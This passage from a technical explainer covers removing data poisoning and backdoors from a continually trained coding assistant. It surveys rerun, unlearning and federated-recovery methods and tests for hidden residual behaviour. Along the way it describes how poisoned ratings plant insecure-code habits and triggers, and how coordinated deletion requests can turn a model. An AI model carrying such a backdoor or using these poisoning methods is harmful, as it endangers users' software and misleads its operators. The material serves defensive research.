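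The old checkpoint can also help with the repair itself. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, ask why a developer shouldn't simply use a checkpoint from before the unwanted data, and answer that the model would lose the knowledge and abilities it gained afterwards. They instead train the old checkpoint on the forget set alone, measure how its weights change, and subtract a scaled version of that change from the current model:

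repaired weights = current weights − α · (change in the old checkpoint)

In the one-weight model, training the old checkpoint on the poisoned 20 moves it from 2 to 11, a change of 9. Two honest updates each halved the poison's effect, so α should be 0.25. The repaired weight is then 5.75 − 2.25 = 3.5, the target of selective forgetting. With α = 1, it is −3.25, the same wrong answer as before. In a language model, nobody knows how much of the effect remains, so the developer has to find a suitable α by testing.

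## Removing feedback by rerunning later updates

In the one-weight model, rerunning the updates from the weight of 2 without the attacker's 20 gives the target of 3.5. The operator doesn't need to know how much the attack still affects the weight, but has to repeat all the other updates made since the attack began.

Cao and Yang's 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, gave the field of machine unlearning its name and addressed polluted training data. In one of their examples, retraining Zozzle, a program that detects malicious JavaScript, to forget one polluted example took more than a day, during which it stayed vulnerable. To avoid this retraining, Cao and Yang rewrote such programs so that the model is calculated only from a small number of sums over the training data. To forget an example, the operator subtracts its contribution from each sum and recalculates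 the model, which took less than a second for Zozzle.

A spam filter that counts words can remove fake messages by subtracting their counts. Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 30 of 100 spam messages, and 20 of the 100 turn out to be fakes that all contain it. Subtracting them leaves 10 in 80, so the rate falls from 30% to 12.5%, whatever order the messages arrived in. A language model's weights aren't sums of this kind, because each gradient depends on the weights left by earlier examples. To remove an example, the operator has to rerun the updates that followed it.

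### The procedure and its cost

In the invented example, a rerun would go as follows:

1. Save the day 90 weights and the full log, and pause the daily updates. New ratings still go into the log.
2. Restore the day 30 checkpoint with its optimiser state, or an earlier one if the start of the attack is uncertain.
3. Mark the forget set so that training skips it, and remove it from the rehearsal store and any reward model's training data.
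4. Repeat the updates for days 31 to 90 in their original order, and save a new checkpoint after each.
5. Test the repaired model.
6. Release it to a few users and then to everyone. Label the old checkpoints from days 31 to 90 as poisoned, so that nobody restores one by mistake.
7. Screen the ratings that arrived during the repair, train on them and resume the daily updates.

A damaged log could spoil the whole rerun, so the operator should check the log first. Abdullah X's system attaches a checksum to every 32-byte log record for this purpose.

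With a perfect forget set, the operator repeats 60 updates on 594,000 ratings. It can divide each update among more machines, but it can't start day 45's update before day 44's has finished. New ratings also keep arriving. If the operator can repeat r days of updates in one day, the time it needs to catch up completely is:

60/r + 60/r² + 60/r³ + … = 60 / (r − 1) days

If each update takes an hour, r is 24 and the operator catches up in 2.6 days. If each takes 12 hours, r is 2 and catching up takes 60 days, and if each takes a full day, the operator never catches up.

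Testing checkpoints during the rerun can save some of this work. Suppose the bad behaviour originally became visible on day 47. If it is also visible in the new day 47 checkpoint, the operator can stop and look for missed accounts instead of repeating the other 43 updates. If the operator later finds another malicious account, they can restart from the new checkpoint saved just before that account's first rating.

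### Honest ratings of a poisoned model

Of the 594,000 ordinary ratings in the rerun, 584,200 (98%) came from day 32 or later, when honest users were rating a model that the attacker had changed.

Cao and Yang wanted systems to forget a piece of data together with its lineage, meaning everything the system later derived from it. Honest users' ratings after an attack are arguably part of the lineage of the attacker's ratings, because the attacker's ratings changed the model's weights, which changed the answers those users judged.

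Suppose the attack taught the assistant to leave security checks out of programs, and 1% of its answers from day 32 onwards had this fault. Honest users rated about 5,800 of these answers. If 60% of those ratings favoured the shorter code, the log contains about 3,500 honest votes for insecure programs and 2,300 against. A rerun without the 200 accounts' feedback would still train on all these votes, and could teach the assistant to leave out the checks again.

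The operator therefore has to decide what the rerun should aim for.

| What the operator does with the log | Ratings left | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes only the attacker's ratings | 594,000 | Keeps honest approval of bad answers |
| Also deletes honest ratings of answers with the known fault | About 588,000 | Misses effects that nobody has recognised |
| Also deletes every honest rating of the changed model | 9,800 | Loses almost as much as a rollback |
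| Replaces those ratings with what users would have said to a clean model | Unknown | The log doesn't contain this information |

Deleting the ratings of visibly faulty answers removes only 1% of the ordinary feedback and is probably worth doing whenever a program can detect the fault. The operator could also ask trusted reviewers to rate those 5,800 answers again. The operator can do neither for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

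The last row of the table describes the ideal repair, but it can't be calculated from the log. Suppose a user asks for a login page on day 40, receives one without a password check and votes it down. A clean model would have written a longer program with the check. The user might have approved of that program, or might dislike all long programs and have voted it down too, and the log is the same either way. Different answers would also have led users to ask different follow-up questions, and might have kept some users who left.

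Hu and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their theory of online unlearning by assuming the whole stream is fixed in advance. Deleting an item then means replacing it with a "skip", a step that doesn't change the model's weights. For an assistant, that corresponds to deleting only the attacker's ratings.

### Old ratings and a new model

The stored ratings are also no longer on-policy. On day 45, users rated answers from the original day 44 checkpoint, but the rerun trains a different model. This matters most for methods like the one used to train Cursor's Tab, which needs outputs from the current weights. KTO and DPO can train on stored answers, so they suit a rerun better, but they still learn only from answers the old model gave.

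An operator that recorded the probability of each answer can partly correct for the change by weighting its rating:

weight = π_rerun(y | x) / π_served(y | x)

Here π_served is the model that wrote answer y to prompt x, and π_rerun is the model in the rerun. Suppose the served model, which was poisoned, gave an insecure answer 30% of the time, and the rerun model gives it 5% of the time. Ratings of that answer get a weight of 0.05/0.30 ≈ 0.17. If the only alternative is a secure answer, its ratings get a weight of 0.95/0.70 ≈ 1.36.

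The weights become erratic for long answers because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the new model makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145, so one user's vote counts as 145 votes. The operator can cap the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. Weighting also can't supply ratings for answers the old model never gave, or correct for the different questions users might have asked a different model.

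### Deletion requests that depend on the model

Users also react to a model when they decide what to delete. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, showed that this can stop SISA from giving exactly the same result as retraining, which it otherwise does. SISA splits the data at random among several separate models.

Gupta and colleagues imagine a data set that contains every example twice, divided at random among three simple models. Each model returns the correct label for an example it has seen and a dummy answer otherwise. The majority vote is correct only if the two copies went to different models, which happens about two thirds of the time. Someone who watches the votes can request deletion of all the examples that the vote gets right. Both copies of each remaining example are then in the same model, so the vote is wrong on all the remaining data. Full retraining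 would divide that data at random again, and the vote would be right on about two thirds of it. Gupta and colleagues also detected this difference between deletion and full retraining in experiments on three image data sets.

The problem arises when a method reuses old random choices after people have seen their effects. Deterministic methods are safe, as are methods that use only random choices made after the request. For other methods, the paper proposes differential privacy, which adds randomness to limit how much an output can reveal about any one input. Here it protects the random choices made in training rather than people's data. The researchers concede that their guarantee is too weak to be useful in most realistic settings, though modest noise defeated their own attack.

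An operator tracing an attack is in a similar position, because it chooses the forget set by studying the poisoned model. Repeating the updates with new random seeds would reduce this dependence, but the operator could no longer compare the rerun with the log bit for bit. The risk seems small if the operator removes whole accounts based on evidence such as shared payment details.

Hostile deletion requests are a bigger worry because, as *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out, users may coordinate them. Suppose an attacker controls 400 accounts and uses 200 to vote for insecure programs and 200 to vote against similar ones. The votes roughly cancel, and the assistant behaves normally. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the second group's data. Even a perfectly accurate rerun removes the opposing votes, so the assistant learns to write insecure programs.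 The operator should therefore test a model after a privacy deletion as carefully as after any other update.

Honest people can also affect each other with their requests. The same paper describes Bob, whose personal information the model reveals only after the company processes a batch of requests and publishes the final version. By then it is too late for him to make his own request. If the company handled requests one at a time and published each new model, he could react.

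### Starting from a later checkpoint

An operator could shorten the rerun by starting after the unwanted data first entered training and accepting a small remaining influence. Mu and Klabjan (2024) calculated how much random noise would hide that influence in *Rewind-to-Delete*. Their algorithm saves the weights K steps before training ends and adds noise to the final weights. To forget some data, it restores the saved weights, trains for K steps on the rest of the data, and adds noise again.

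The aim is (ε, δ) certified unlearning. Let X be the weights after unlearning and Y the weights after training without the forget set. For every set S of possible weights, the method must ensure that:

P[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[Y ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with X and Y exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is tiny, an outcome with a 10% chance after retraining has at most about an 11% chance after unlearning. The standard deviation of the noise is:

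σ = 2mG · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε)

h(K) = [ (1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1 ] · (1 + ηL)^K

Here m is the number of examples to forget out of n, η is the step size, G is the maximum length of a gradient, and L is the limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The factor h(K) falls to zero as K approaches T, because a full rewind is the same as retraining. For example, with T = 100, ηL = 0.01 and 1% of the data to forget, rewinding 50 steps reduces the noise needed by 38% compared with not rewinding, rewinding 75 steps reduces it by 65%, and rewinding 90 steps reduces it by 85%.

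The proof assumes a smooth loss, gradients of limited length, and training that uses the whole of one fixed data set at every step. Every checkpoint saved after the start was therefore trained on the forget set, which is why the method needs noise. The day 30 checkpoint in the invented example was not trained on any poisoned ratings, so a rerun from there needs no noise. Starting from day 40 would leave the effect of 2,000 poisoned ratings in the weights, and the theorem doesn't give the amount of noise needed to hide it, because the data changes each day.

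In the larger experiment, Mu and Klabjan trained a classifier to label photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, then removed some of the celebrities. They used large batches instead of the full data set and added a fixed amount of noise. The score below is the chance that the classifier ranks a random man and a random woman in the right order.

| Model | Removed celebrities | Test images |
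|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| After rewinding 74% of training | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Full retraining without noise | 94.6% | 98.4% |

The rewound model did worse on the removed faces than a model that had never seen them, so it evidently lost more than it needed to, probably because of the noise. A second test, on hospital records, provides little evidence, because even full retraining changed the scores by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

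*Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) extends the proof to training on small random batches. It also shows why the guarantee is hard to use with neural networks. For a bowl-shaped loss, training with and without the forget set leads to similar weights, but for a general loss the two sets of weights can diverge exponentially. On the celebrity photographs, rewinding lowered performance on the forget set without bringing the weights noticeably closer to those of the retrained model.

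### Estimating the repeated updates

The operator could instead repeat all the updates but calculate only some of them exactly. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, developed this approach for federated learning, where retraining would require thousands of phones to do their work again. During the original training, the server saves the model from each round and the gradient that each participant, or client, sent. After identifying the malicious clients, it goes back to the initial model and estimates what each remaining client would now send:

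ĝ = g_old + H(ŵ − w_old)

Here w_old and g_old are the old weights and gradient, ŵ is the recovered model's weights in the same round, and H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. In the one-weight model, the gradient for an honest 4 is (w − 4)/2, so H is ½. After the poison, the old weight was 11 and the old gradient 3.5. The rerun's weight is 2, so the estimated gradient is 3.5 + ½(2 − 11) = −1. Subtracting −1 from 2 gives 3, the correct weight. Reusing the old gradients unchanged gives −3.25 after the two honest updates, the same error as subtracting the attacker's step. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, reusing old gradients produced models little better than random guessing.

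Nobody can calculate H exactly for a large network, so FedRecover approximates it from recent rounds in which clients sent exact gradients. It requests exact gradients in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also requests them whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests cover 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 rounds, or 11%.

In one test, 40 of 100 clients were malicious, and the backdoor they planted in a handwritten-digit classifier worked every time. FedRecover cut the backdoor's success rate to 1%. It matched the accuracy of full retraining and saved the clients 88% of the work. It usually did as well as full retraining even when some malicious clients escaped detection. These results on small networks are better evidence than the formal bound, which assumes a bowl-shaped loss that neural networks generally don't have.

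The assistant's operator already has all the ratings, so it would be saving its own computing time. Storage is the main obstacle. For a model with 11.1 GB of weights, storing a separate gradient for each of 10,000 ratings would take 111 TB a day. Cao and colleagues mention an earlier method, DeltaGrad, that instead calculates gradients for the examples to be forgotten. If each daily update were a single step, the operator could store one total gradient a day, then later calculate the gradients of the 6,000 poisoned ratings at the old weights and subtract them. It would still have to estimate H for a large language model, and neither result shows that this is practical.

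Crab, the system Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) present in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, reduces the storage and the number of repeated rounds. It keeps 42% of the gradients, from 70% of the clients in 60% of the rounds. Recovery starts from the latest saved model on which the malicious clients have had little influence. Clients then calculate new gradients, and the server rescales each one to the length of the corresponding old gradient. Each recovery round took 0.68 seconds instead of 1.47 on handwritten digits, but 11.64 instead of 12.14 on a harder set of photographs. Starting from a slightly poisoned model is risky if later training can strengthen a backdoor, as it did in the experiments by Lai and colleagues.

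Most of the more recent work is also in the federated setting. *PDLRecover* (2025) lets clients rebuild a model together without revealing their individual updates. *FedTrident* (2026) saves storage by keeping one running total per client, and it subtracts the attacker's total from the model. The paper acknowledges that each model affects all later training, which is why plain subtraction failed in the one-weight example. *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (2025) describes online algorithms for a stream of deletion requests as a significant research gap.

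In federated recovery, an honest client can calculate a correct gradient for the recovered model because its photographs are the same whichever model the server sends. An assistant's operator can also calculate a new gradient from an old rating, but that rating was given to an answer the poisoned model wrote.

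## Removing influence directly from the current weights

In the invented example, rerunning 60 daily updates could take the operator weeks. Approximate unlearning adjusts the day 90 weights instead and usually takes far less computing time, but the operator can't be sure that a little extra training will produce a model like one trained without the malicious feedback.

### Running training backwards

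The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss L, while gradient ascent raises it on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η · ∇L_forget(θ)

In the one-weight model, the final weight is 5.75, the poisoned value is 20 and the target is 3.5. An ascent step the size of a training step moves the weight to 5.75 + ½(5.75 − 20) = −1.375, which is past the target, and a second moves it to −12.06. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from 20 by 1.5, so the weight never settles. The operator has to stop at the right moment but can't tell from the forget set when that is.

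Under KTO, gradient ascent on a poisoned rating changes the weights exactly as training on the opposite rating would. The losses for an upvote and a downvote of the same answer always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. In the tracing example, the ratings from the 380 suspect accounts included about 9,000 ordinary ones flagged by mistake. A rerun would only leave these out, but gradient ascent would teach the assistant the opposite of what those users wanted.

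*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) describes another fault, called trigger shifting. Suppose that when the trigger is present, a classifier gives the attacker's label a probability of 90% and two other labels 8% and 2%. An ascent step of size η lowers the score of the attacker's label by 0.1η and raises the other two by 0.08η and 0.02η. The label in second place gains the most, whether or not it is correct. The trigger may then produce a different wrong answer, and the model would pass a test that checks only for the original one.

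Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the push as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. The operator trains the model to lower this loss:

L_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) · E[ log σ( −β · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ) ]

The symbols mean the same as in KTO, except that π_ref is now the model just before unlearning. Each NPO step equals a gradient ascent step on the answer's log-probability, multiplied by:

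2 / ( 1 + (π_ref / π_θ)^β )

This factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it falls to 2/11, or about 0.18, once the answer is a tenth as likely as before. NPO is therefore less likely than gradient ascent to severely damage the model, but it still doesn't account for how likely a clean model would be to give the answer. SimNPO, a variant, leaves out the reference model.

### Protecting the rest of the model

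Gradient ascent and NPO use only the forget set, so nothing in their formulas protects the assistant's other abilities. Developers often add ordinary training on the retain set to counter this. SCRUB builds it in, by alternating between two kinds of step:

forget step: θ ← θ + η · ∇KL( p_old ‖ p_θ )

retain step: θ ← θ − η · ∇[ KL( p_old ‖ p_θ ) + λ · L_retain(θ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here p_old is the original model's output, p_θ is the new model's output, and λ sets the weight of the ordinary training loss. The forget step moves the new model's answers away from the original model's on the forget set, and the retain step keeps them close on the retain set.

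Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does no further training. It measures how important each weight θ_i is to a set of data, using the average squared gradient I_i, and shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set:

if I_forget,i / I_retain,i > α, then θ_i ← θ_i · min( 1, λ · I_retain,i / I_forget,i )

With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight 50 times as important to the forget set shrinks to a fiftieth of its value, while one five times as important stays the same. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) kept this approach but made the measure of importance less sensitive to outliers and added an automatic search for the dampening strength.

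| Method | What it does with the forget set | What it does with the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss | Nothing |
| NPO and SimNPO | Makes the answers less likely, with a brake | Nothing |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the old outputs | Trains on it |
| SSD and Potion | Finds weights to shrink | Compares importance, without training |

### When some of the poison stays hidden

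Any method that trains on the retain set assumes the retain set is clean. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when it isn't in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They poisoned 1% of the training images for two image classifiers (500 of 50,000 for the smaller one) by whitening a few pixels in one corner and changing the label to class zero. They then gave each unlearning method a random share of the poisoned images to forget, from 10% to 100%.

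Even retraining from scratch without the known poisoned images left the trigger working when 80% of the poison had been identified. With 400 of 500 poisoned images removed, the classifier still learned the trigger from the remaining 100, and no clean image contradicted them. SCRUB and ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set also performed poorly. Goel and colleagues found similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data.

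In the invented example, an operator that found 80% of the poison would have identified 160 accounts and 4,800 ratings. The other 40 accounts would leave 1,200 poisoned ratings in the log, 40 a day for 30 days. These would make up only 0.13% of the remaining ratings, but would be 12 times as many as the 100 poisoned examples that had a measurable effect in the image tests by Hillel and colleagues. A rerun could take weeks and bring back much of the bad behaviour. Nobody can say how much would return, because the ratings experiments were very different from the image tests.

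For a privacy request, the best possible result is the model that retraining without the person's data would give, because the person has named everything to remove. After an attack, some of the poison may still be unidentified, so a method that generalises from the known poison to the unknown poison can do better than retraining without the known poison.

In the same tests, SSD restored most of the classifiers' accuracy on pictures with the trigger when just 10% of the poisoned images were known. Goel and colleagues explain that a few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the poisoned images as to the rest, so shrinking them broke the link between the trigger and the label. SSD also lowered accuracy on other images by 8.9 percentage points on the smaller classifier and 3.3 on the larger.

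SSD failed completely in another test, where half the cats were labeled "dog" and half the dogs were labeled "cat". No importance ratio in that test reached 200, which suggests that the confusion was spread across many weights that the classifier also needed for other pictures. A secret trigger in the assistant might resemble the white pixels. A habit of leaving out security checks seems closer to the mislabeled cats and dogs, since it is mixed up with the ability to write programs.

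In similar image tests, Potion healed 93.7% of the poison, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for full retraining. It reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for SSD.

Goel and colleagues also assumed that the known poison is a random sample of all the poison. An operator that traces accounts through shared payment details will find the careless ones, and the other 40 accounts may have used different prompts or even a different trigger. Staff could get closer to a random sample by inspecting randomly chosen ratings, but only about one in 150 would be poisoned, so they would have to inspect about 90,000 to find 600.

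### When the operator has found everything

A complete forget set doesn't solve the problem either. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, SCRUB and SSD. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data for two models: ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures, and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. They then gave each method a list of every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training.

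One attack lowered the classifier's overall accuracy, and another, Witches' Brew, made it misclassify particular pictures. A third taught GPT-2 to misclassify reviews containing a trigger word, such as "Disney". The researchers also added random noise to examples to measure what unlearning leaves behind.

No method dealt with all of these attacks. Continuing to train on clean images worked fairly well against the general attack. The strongest version of that attack cut accuracy to 69.6%, and ten passes through the clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. Continued training usually failed against Witches' Brew. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of Witches' Brew on ResNet-18, but didn't achieve a similar improvement on GPT-2. Against the general attack, gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

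Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why a repair may fail to remove poisoning, which they checked on simple linear models. Removing poisoned examples requires a larger change in the weights than removing the same number of clean ones, so a short repair may stop too soon. Training on clean examples also barely moves the weights in the required direction. Suppose one weight handles ordinary reviews and another responds only to the trigger. Ordinary reviews give the trigger's weight a gradient of zero, so training on them would never change it.

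*MUBox* (2025) reports similar failures even when all the poisoned examples are known. In its tests on ResNet-18, two methods preserved ordinary accuracy, but the attack still worked almost every time. An operator who judged these repairs by a general benchmark would wrongly conclude that they had succeeded.

### Newer repairs for backdoors

More recent methods make less use of the poisoned examples themselves and more of what the operator knows about the attack. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, assume that the original data has gone but that the operator knows the trigger. Their method, CUTS, works as follows:

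1. Collect a small set of new examples, add the trigger and give them the attacker's label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the current model on them, which makes the backdoor stronger.
3. Subtract a multiple of the resulting change from the current weights:

θ_repaired = θ − α · (θ_copy − θ)

4. Increase α until the attack success rate on the new examples falls to 1%.

This resembles the method by Rezaei and colleagues, which measures the change on an old checkpoint instead. Mozafari and colleagues tested methods on a large pretrained image model and scored them by multiplying the model's ordinary accuracy by the share of attacks that failed. CUTS averaged 90.3%, close to the 94.5% of a model trained without the poisoned data, while Potion scored 54.5%. On a ten-class image dataset, Potion did very well with 2% of the data poisoned, but with 10% poisoned the repaired model's accuracy was 10.5%, about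 the same as guessing. The researchers gave Potion no retain set, which may partly explain this.

Chapagain and colleagues' method, TICU, trains a model to ignore the trigger. It takes a clean sentence, makes a second copy with the suspected trigger inserted, and penalises any difference in the model's response:

L = L_clean + KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) + 0.1 · (1 − cos(h, h′)) + 0.05 · ‖θ − θ_old‖²

Here p and q are the outputs for the clean and altered sentences, and h and h′ are the model's internal signals for them. The last term limits how far the weights move. The method compares the whole output, not just the attacker's label, so it would penalise trigger shifting like any other difference.

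The tests compared TICU with the best of several older methods, including NPO, on text classifiers with up to seven billion parameters. The main measure was how close each repaired model's accuracy on triggered sentences came to that of a model retrained on clean data. TICU came closest in 30 of 45 settings. In one of them it was 0.36 percentage points away, compared with 12.1 for NPO. But when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, one Mistral model repaired with TICU was still 31.7 points away. TICU also has to infer the trigger from examples that a detector has flagged, so a poor detector would spoil the repair. *DUP* (2025) depends on detection too, but it puts its repair in a LoRA adapter, which should make a bad repair easy to remove.

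An operator who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger might still benefit from removing a different backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six language models of up to eight billion parameters, each containing several backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words that caused a specific behavior, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which the trigger appeared in 1% of the samples and had no effect.

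In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that controlled capitalization. Training on clean text alone did not have this effect. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. Bouger and colleagues propose that a defender could plant a backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that such a procedure cut attack success to about 1% and kept accuracy on clean inputs at about 99%.

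This method is the most promising for the operator in the invented example, who may never learn the trigger. But all the triggers in Bouger and colleagues' tests had the same form, so the models may only have learned to ignore strings of three odd words, and a natural phrase might still work as a trigger. The tests of CUTS, TICU and this method also used backdoors planted by training directly on poisoned examples, so they give little evidence about poison that arrives as ratings, a few at a time, in a model that keeps learning afterwards.

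### Why the same repair can give different results

Methods that use only the forget set have a more basic limit. The one-weight model shows why gradient ascent drives apart models that learned the same data in different orders, as in the theorem by Yu and colleagues. The final weight is 5.75 if the attacker's 20 arrived second and 11.75 if it arrived last, a gap of 6. One ascent step moves the weights to −1.375 and 7.625, which widens the gap to 9, and a second step widens it to 13.5. No fixed number of steps can bring both weights close to the target of 3.5.

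In the general theorem, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions eventually grows at least as fast as (1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of ascent steps and ρ is a positive number that depends on the step size and the forget set. At most one of the two repairs can then succeed, and a method without access to the order of training can't determine which.

Yu and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models in four stages, which taught instruction-following, facts about fictional authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They put the refusal stage first, second, third or last, kept the other stages in the same order, and then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. The models diverged within a few steps.

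Models are slower to forget material they have just learned, which the researchers call the recency effect. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but only by 2.9 when it had learned them last. Material learned last was the slowest to be forgotten in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method in their results table, though their text mentions only one exception. They don't have an established explanation for the effect. In the invented example, it suggests that the same repair would work more slowly on day 61 than on day 90.

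The order of training also affected whether unlearning one answer extended to another wording of it. In a smaller experiment, they taught a Llama model two differently worded unsafe answers to each of 40 prompts, along with a refusal, in six different orders. They then unlearned one wording. This made the other wording unlikely too in only two of the six orders. An operator who made an assistant unlearn one way of writing an insecure login page might find that it still writes another.

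*On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning* found that going through the same forget-set examples in a different order changed the balance between forgetting them and keeping other abilities.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that some repairs are impossible for any method that is given only the trained model and the forget set. For example, a model might store only the median of its data. The data sets 1, 10, 20 and 9, 10, 20 both have a median of 10, but after 20 is deleted, the correct median is 5.5 for the first and 9.5 for the second. A method that is given only the stored 10 and the request to delete 20 can't determine which answer is right. To support many different deletions, the trained model would have to retain much more information about its data than it needs for its ordinary task.

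The operator in the invented example can avoid these limits by also using its log and checkpoints. The limits matter more to a company that fine-tunes someone else's model and has never seen the original data.

### Blocking requests and repeating repairs

An operator can also leave the weights alone and stop certain requests from reaching the model. *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) trains a separate program to compare each prompt with a stored list of things the system should forget. If the prompt is similar enough to an item, the system refuses to answer. New items take effect at once, and the model's other knowledge stays almost intact however many the operator adds.

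Such a filter leaves the influence in the weights, but it could block a known trigger within minutes, which makes it a good emergency measure. It can't recognise an unknown trigger, and if the attack affected all code that handles passwords, the assistant would have to refuse many reasonable requests. Daily training would also continue from the poisoned weights, and later updates might strengthen the planted behaviour, as they did in the experiments by Lai and colleagues.

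Bae and colleagues developed the filter because methods that change the weights tend to do more damage as requests accumulate. Each repair starts from the weights left by the last one and usually misses its target slightly. If every repair removed 1% of the assistant's remaining accuracy, 20 repairs would leave about 82% of the original accuracy (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The operator can limit this damage by collecting requests and handling them together. If it finds more malicious accounts soon after a repair, it should return to the saved day 90 weights and unlearn the enlarged forget set from there, rather than repair the current model again.

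Approximate unlearning is most useful when a rerun is impossible or too slow. If each daily update takes 12 hours, repeating 60 of them takes 30 days. A repair limited to 10% of the original training would use the equivalent of nine updates, or four and a half days. Approximate unlearning is also worth trying when the operator knows the trigger but has found only some of the poisoned ratings, because a rerun that includes the rest might restore the backdoor.

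The case for direct removal is weaker for a diffuse habit, because the operator is likely either to leave some of it behind or to damage related skills. A rerun with a nearly complete forget set is probably safer. The operator can still use a quick repair in the meantime, as long as it keeps the original day 90 weights and doesn't train the next day's update on top of a repair it may later discard.

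## Checking that the poison is gone and the useful learning remains

A repair may leave the planted behaviour in place, or it may destroy much of what honest users taught the model. The operator therefore needs a separate test for each problem and should release the repaired model only if it passes both.

### Testing for the planted behaviour

The removal test first measures how often the attack still succeeds on the prompts that exposed it. That rate should match a clean model's, which may not be zero. If the invented assistant left a security check out of 5% of its programs on day 30 and 30% on day 90, a good repair should bring the rate back to about 5%. A rate of 0% might mean the assistant now refuses such requests. Pawelczyk and colleagues similarly warn that poor performance on the forget set doesn't prove forgetting, because a model can do badly on those examples and still retain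 information about them.

The operator should also test with reworded prompts that the repair did not use, since unlearning one wording of an answer often leaves another intact. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, cites an experiment that recovered 54% of supposedly forgotten knowledge by adding optimised text to the end of prompts. The survey also notes that one attack on unlearned models can produce knowledge a model never had, so the operator should try the same prompts on the day 30 checkpoint for comparison.

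A small test can easily miss rare behaviour. If the bad answer never appears in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Testing more ordinary prompts won't rule out a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger.

The natural check is to compare the repaired model with one trained without the poison, but an operator that could repeat the full training run might not need an approximate repair. The operator can instead test the repair method on a smaller model. It could train this model on ten days of trusted feedback plus 200 poisoned ratings that it wrote itself, apply the repair, and compare the result with a second small model trained without those ratings. The operator knows all the poison in this experiment but may not know all the poison in the real log, so it still has to test the repaired assistant directly.

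### Can brief training bring it back?

A repair may hide a behaviour without removing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to suppress unwanted knowledge that remains in the model. A relearning test checks for this by training the repaired model a little more and measuring how quickly the behaviour returns.

*BLADE* (2026) tests the unlearned model by training it once on the whole forget set, at a low learning rate, and comparing its overall score before and after. The paper's own method and a rival both scored worse after this training. *Erase or Hide?* uses only part of the forget set for the extra training and checks whether the rest comes back too. If it does, that is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge, because the extra training didn't include it.

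Any model will learn something from poisoned examples, so the test needs a control. In the invented example, the operator could train a copy of the repaired model and a copy of the day 30 checkpoint on the same 50 poisoned ratings. If the share of insecure programs rises from 5% to 9% in the day 30 copy but from 5% to 27% in the repaired copy, the repair probably hid the habit of writing insecure code instead of removing it. The operator should delete both copies after the test.

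*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this kind of comparison on facts about fictional authors. Models repaired with gradient ascent or NPO recovered the facts quickly. Models repaired with the paper's own method took longer, but not as long as retrained models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes that facts return because most unlearning changes the dominant components of a model's internal signals, and further training easily reverses those changes. The paper's method targets the minor components instead, where it suggests changes are harder to undo.

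Even harmless training data can revive forgotten material. *BLUR* (2025) cites models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical articles and regained some of it after training on general-purpose data. In its own tests, models recovered more when the new data overlapped more with the forgotten data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) again uses a retrained model as the control, since harmless data should ideally not make that model produce the forgotten content. Training on harmless data is the most realistic version of the test for the assistant, because it will train on the next day's ratings.

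### Measuring what the repair kept

For preservation, the operator can compare three models on the same questions:

share of gain kept = (repaired score − day 30 score) / (day 90 score − day 30 score)

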